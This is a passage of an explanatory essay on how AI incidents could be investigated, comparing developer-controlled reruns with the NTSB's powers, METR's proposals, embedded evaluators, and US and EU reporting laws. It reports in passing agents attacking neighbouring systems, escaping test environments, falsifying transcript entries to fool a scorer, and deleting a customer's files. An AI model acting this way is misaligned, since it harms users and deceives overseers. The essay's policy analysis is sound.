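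Anthropic also gave its incident logs to newer models and sampled their next turn. At the point just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 itself about 23% of the time. But Opus 5 almost never declined at the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours. Anthropic cautions that the newer models were continuing another model's work and might never have reached that position on their own.

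Text from a real log helps make a simulation convincing only until the log ends and someone has to invent the next tool result. AISI's recreation of its own incident began with a summary of a real run, but Astra still recognised the simulation so often that the researchers left it out of their main results.

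## Who is able to rerun the system, and who decides?

Anthropic could test its explanation of the Mythos 5 attacks because it had the model and chose to run it. OpenAI also had the main model behind the Hugging Face breach but locked it away, so outside investigators couldn't run similar tests. In both cases, the company whose model had misbehaved decided which tests took place, whereas the NTSB decides after an air crash in the United States.

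### What the NTSB can demand

Federal law lets the board subpoena witnesses and evidence, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Its investigators can enter the crash site, take custody of the wreckage and test any part they need. Only the board decides what kind of test to run, who runs it and who may watch, so the maker of a suspect valve can't insist on testing it in private or refuse a test for fear of an embarrassing result.

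The NTSB began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also regulates transport. In 1974 Congress made it a separate agency, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. An accident can expose a regulator's failings as well as a manufacturer's. In 2025 the board blamed the loss of a door plug from Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737, on Boeing's poor training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and named the FAA's ineffective enforcement as a contributing cause.

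The NTSB depends more on industry than on government, because manufacturers and airlines help gather the facts as parties to the investigation. In a study published around 2000, the research institute RAND recommended that the NTSB rely less on the parties' representatives and more on independent investigators. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* raises the same concern, and adds that NTSB investigators often don't visit the scene when a small aircraft crashes, even when someone has died.

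An AI investigator would need the developer's help at least as much as the NTSB needs the manufacturer's. Anthropic's own engineers, with full access, took more than a week to find the bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning, and an outsider working alone would probably have taken much longer. The NTSB can accept this dependence because the parties to an investigation have no vote on the cause, and the board can order another test if it doubts their work.

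The board's conclusions also have unusual legal protection. Nobody may use its accident report, including the finding of probable cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but courts can generally still hear the facts its investigators collected.

The NTSB keeps a public record of who has acted on its recommendations. It says it tracks each one from the day it is issued and closes it only by a vote. Recipients include government agencies, manufacturers, operators and labour unions (the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*). They have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 closed recommendations. This figure excludes open recommendations, so a recipient can delay for years without lowering it.

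### METR's list

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, METR proposed a way for outsiders to investigate such events (METR, *Updates*). Companies would track incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR had already documented 44 such incidents in a May report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

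Investigators need much more than a log to answer the questions METR wants them to ask. They would have to establish what the agent did, how its reasoning changed along the way, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also have to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would deal with the cause.

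| Access METR asks for | What investigators could do with it |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Measure how often the behaviour recurs, and change the situation to see what stops it |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Reconstruct the events and check what the agent knew |
| Staff interviews | Find out which safeguards were active and who knew about earlier warnings |
| AI classifiers run over the training data | Count similar incidents during training |
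| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Test whether those parts produced the behaviour |

Running the models and removing training data both test whether an incident would have happened without a suspected cause. Transcripts, interviews and searches of the training data can suggest a cause but usually can't test it. METR and Redwood had only transcripts and interviews when they investigated the breach in August.

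METR treats removing training data as an optional step for the most thorough investigations. This is sensible because it requires retraining a model, which could cost more than the rest of the investigation. Even without this step, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It suggests publishing basic facts earlier from a narrower inquiry, much as the NTSB does in its preliminary reports.

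### Access by invitation

Outside reviewers used to have very little information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on a document that Anthropic wrote about itself. The three METR researchers had agreed that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it did neither.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require some redactions.

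METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee, then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company couldn't give the committee the missing information. White (2026) conceded in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

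That assessment was about the pace of research, but similar redactions could spoil an incident report. Suppose METR found that an agent stopped deleting folders when Anthropic removed one kind of task from its training. If Anthropic redacted the kind of task, readers would know only that some part of the training caused the deletions, and other developers couldn't check whether their own models had the same problem.

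OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16, it announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, all of which study AI models (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

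In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

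These limits would matter a great deal after an accident. An investigator of the Hugging Face breach would want to read what OpenAI's staff wrote to each other about the early signs of trouble, and to interview anyone whose warnings weren't acted on. Those people might well hesitate to talk if the company had to be told first.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. Both points seem right. Apollo has also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell what it couldn't examine.

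Apollo's and Transluce's plans are for assessing models and tests, not investigating past incidents, but they could help with the next incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators already working on site could also ask for a model and its logs to be saved on the first day of an incident, instead of negotiating access for weeks.

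Models with public weights are the exception, because anyone with the log and enough computing power can rerun them, and the developer can't refuse.

### What companies must report

Reporting laws at least ensure that an authority hears about some incidents. In the EU, the duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems and applies only after harm has happened. California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, goes further in one respect. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, it defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

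- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last of these doesn't require any harm. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition. An earlier version would have covered only disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused a billion dollars in damage.

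The Hugging Face breach may not qualify. It apparently injured nobody, so only the last category could easily fit. Agents did falsify transcript entries, but they did it to fool a scorer that didn't exist. The category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion may not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, but OpenAI could still argue that the deception didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The invented design firm's lost folder would clearly fall outside all four categories.

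A report also doesn't get the model rerun. It tells an official that something happened, and the company keeps the weights.

The European Commission has powers that come much closer to ordering a rerun than anything in the American laws. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code.

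The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because agents from both companies had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

But the Commission also enforces the law, and Congress separated accident investigation from enforcement in 1974. A company facing a fine has good reason to hand over only what it must. The Commission would also find it awkward to conclude that its own weak supervision had contributed to an accident, as the NTSB concluded about the FAA's.

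US senators have also asked questions. Senator Josh Hawley gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 of them, and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter, midian182 reports in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. In a letter reproduced by Capitol Releases (2026), a senator asked whether OpenAI had restricted information for METR and Redwood's investigation. Such questions can expose a gap in an investigation, but written answers can't replace testing the system.

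### Proposals for an AI accident board

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation as OpenAI had limited the August investigation (Fortune, 2026). Fortune itself called for a regulator with the power to investigate AI incidents and compel companies to turn over evidence.

The most detailed American proposal is for one state, Utah. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes the framework, which Michelle Sipics wrote for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy at the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out AI products with exemptions from some rules. Sipics found that the office had no clear process for responding when one of those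 products causes harm.

Under Sipics's framework, officials, developers and industry experts would investigate together and look for root causes instead of someone to punish. Companies in the sandbox would sign a pledge to publish the findings, much as the NTSB publishes its own. Sipics modelled this on aviation and health care, where investigators' findings feed back into training and design.

Utah has an advantage because it can offer companies exemptions in return for their cooperation. But a pledge to cooperate is much weaker than a subpoena. Many of the companies in a sandbox also probably build their products on someone else's model. Such a company could hand over its prompts and scaffold, but couldn't let the state rerun a hosted model after the provider had changed or withdrawn it. Sipics acknowledges that a consistent national approach is "a ways off".

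A national board could solve this problem if it could order a provider to preserve a model, its serving software and the relevant logs, and could decide for itself which tests to run. METR's invited investigators have neither power. The power to preserve evidence is more urgent, because investigators can argue about tests for months as long as the evidence survives.

### Secrets, security, cost and lawsuits

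AI companies object that an investigation would expose their trade secrets. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help attackers and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI withheld some figures from the August report to protect its intellectual property.

The law also protects aircraft manufacturers' trade secrets, but it does not let the manufacturer make the final decision on disclosure. The NTSB can keep a trade secret confidential or, if public safety requires it, publish it after notifying the company. An AI board could follow the same rule. Some details would still be redacted, and probably should be, since a method for speeding up AI research may be dangerous in itself, but a board with no commercial interest would choose which ones.

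Security is a more serious concern. A stolen copy of a model's weights can't be recalled, and every extra person with access adds some risk. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Investigators don't need a copy of the weights for most reruns. They can work in the provider's building, choosing the inputs and receiving the outputs while the weights stay on the provider's machines. They have to rely on the provider to load the right model, but they can check this by feeding the original log back in, as long as the provider can't tamper with the log.

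The cost depends on the kind of test. If a log is a million tokens long and input costs $5 per million tokens, running its last step 300 times would cost about $1,500, plus the price of the new text. That is far less than the $400,000 of computing that Wijk and colleagues used to read the transcripts of the breach. Letting agents continue for hours with live tools costs much more than rerunning one step, and retraining a large model costs more still.

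A board wouldn't have to investigate every incident in the same depth. In 2025 the NTSB's members voted on 18 investigation reports and delegated 1,418 to staff. An AI board could check most incidents with a few dozen reruns and save the expensive experiments for the worst. Funding for this work exists. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, though it plans to spend this on much else besides investigations. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

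Companies also have reason to fear lawsuits, and a rule like aviation's may protect them less than it seems to. The NTSB's rule keeps its conclusions about cause out of damages cases but leaves the facts available. If an agent deletes a folder in 31 of 100 reruns, that rate seems to count as a fact. It also applies to every customer who gave the agent a similar folder, whereas a test of one broken valve may show little about other valves. A provider's lawyers could reasonably advise it never to measure the rate.

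Legislators could protect rerun results in the same way as the finding of cause, which would make companies more willing to cooperate. But the design firm's customer, who lost the only copy of the files, then couldn't use the best evidence of what happened. The customer also couldn't produce that evidence independently, because doing so requires the provider's model.
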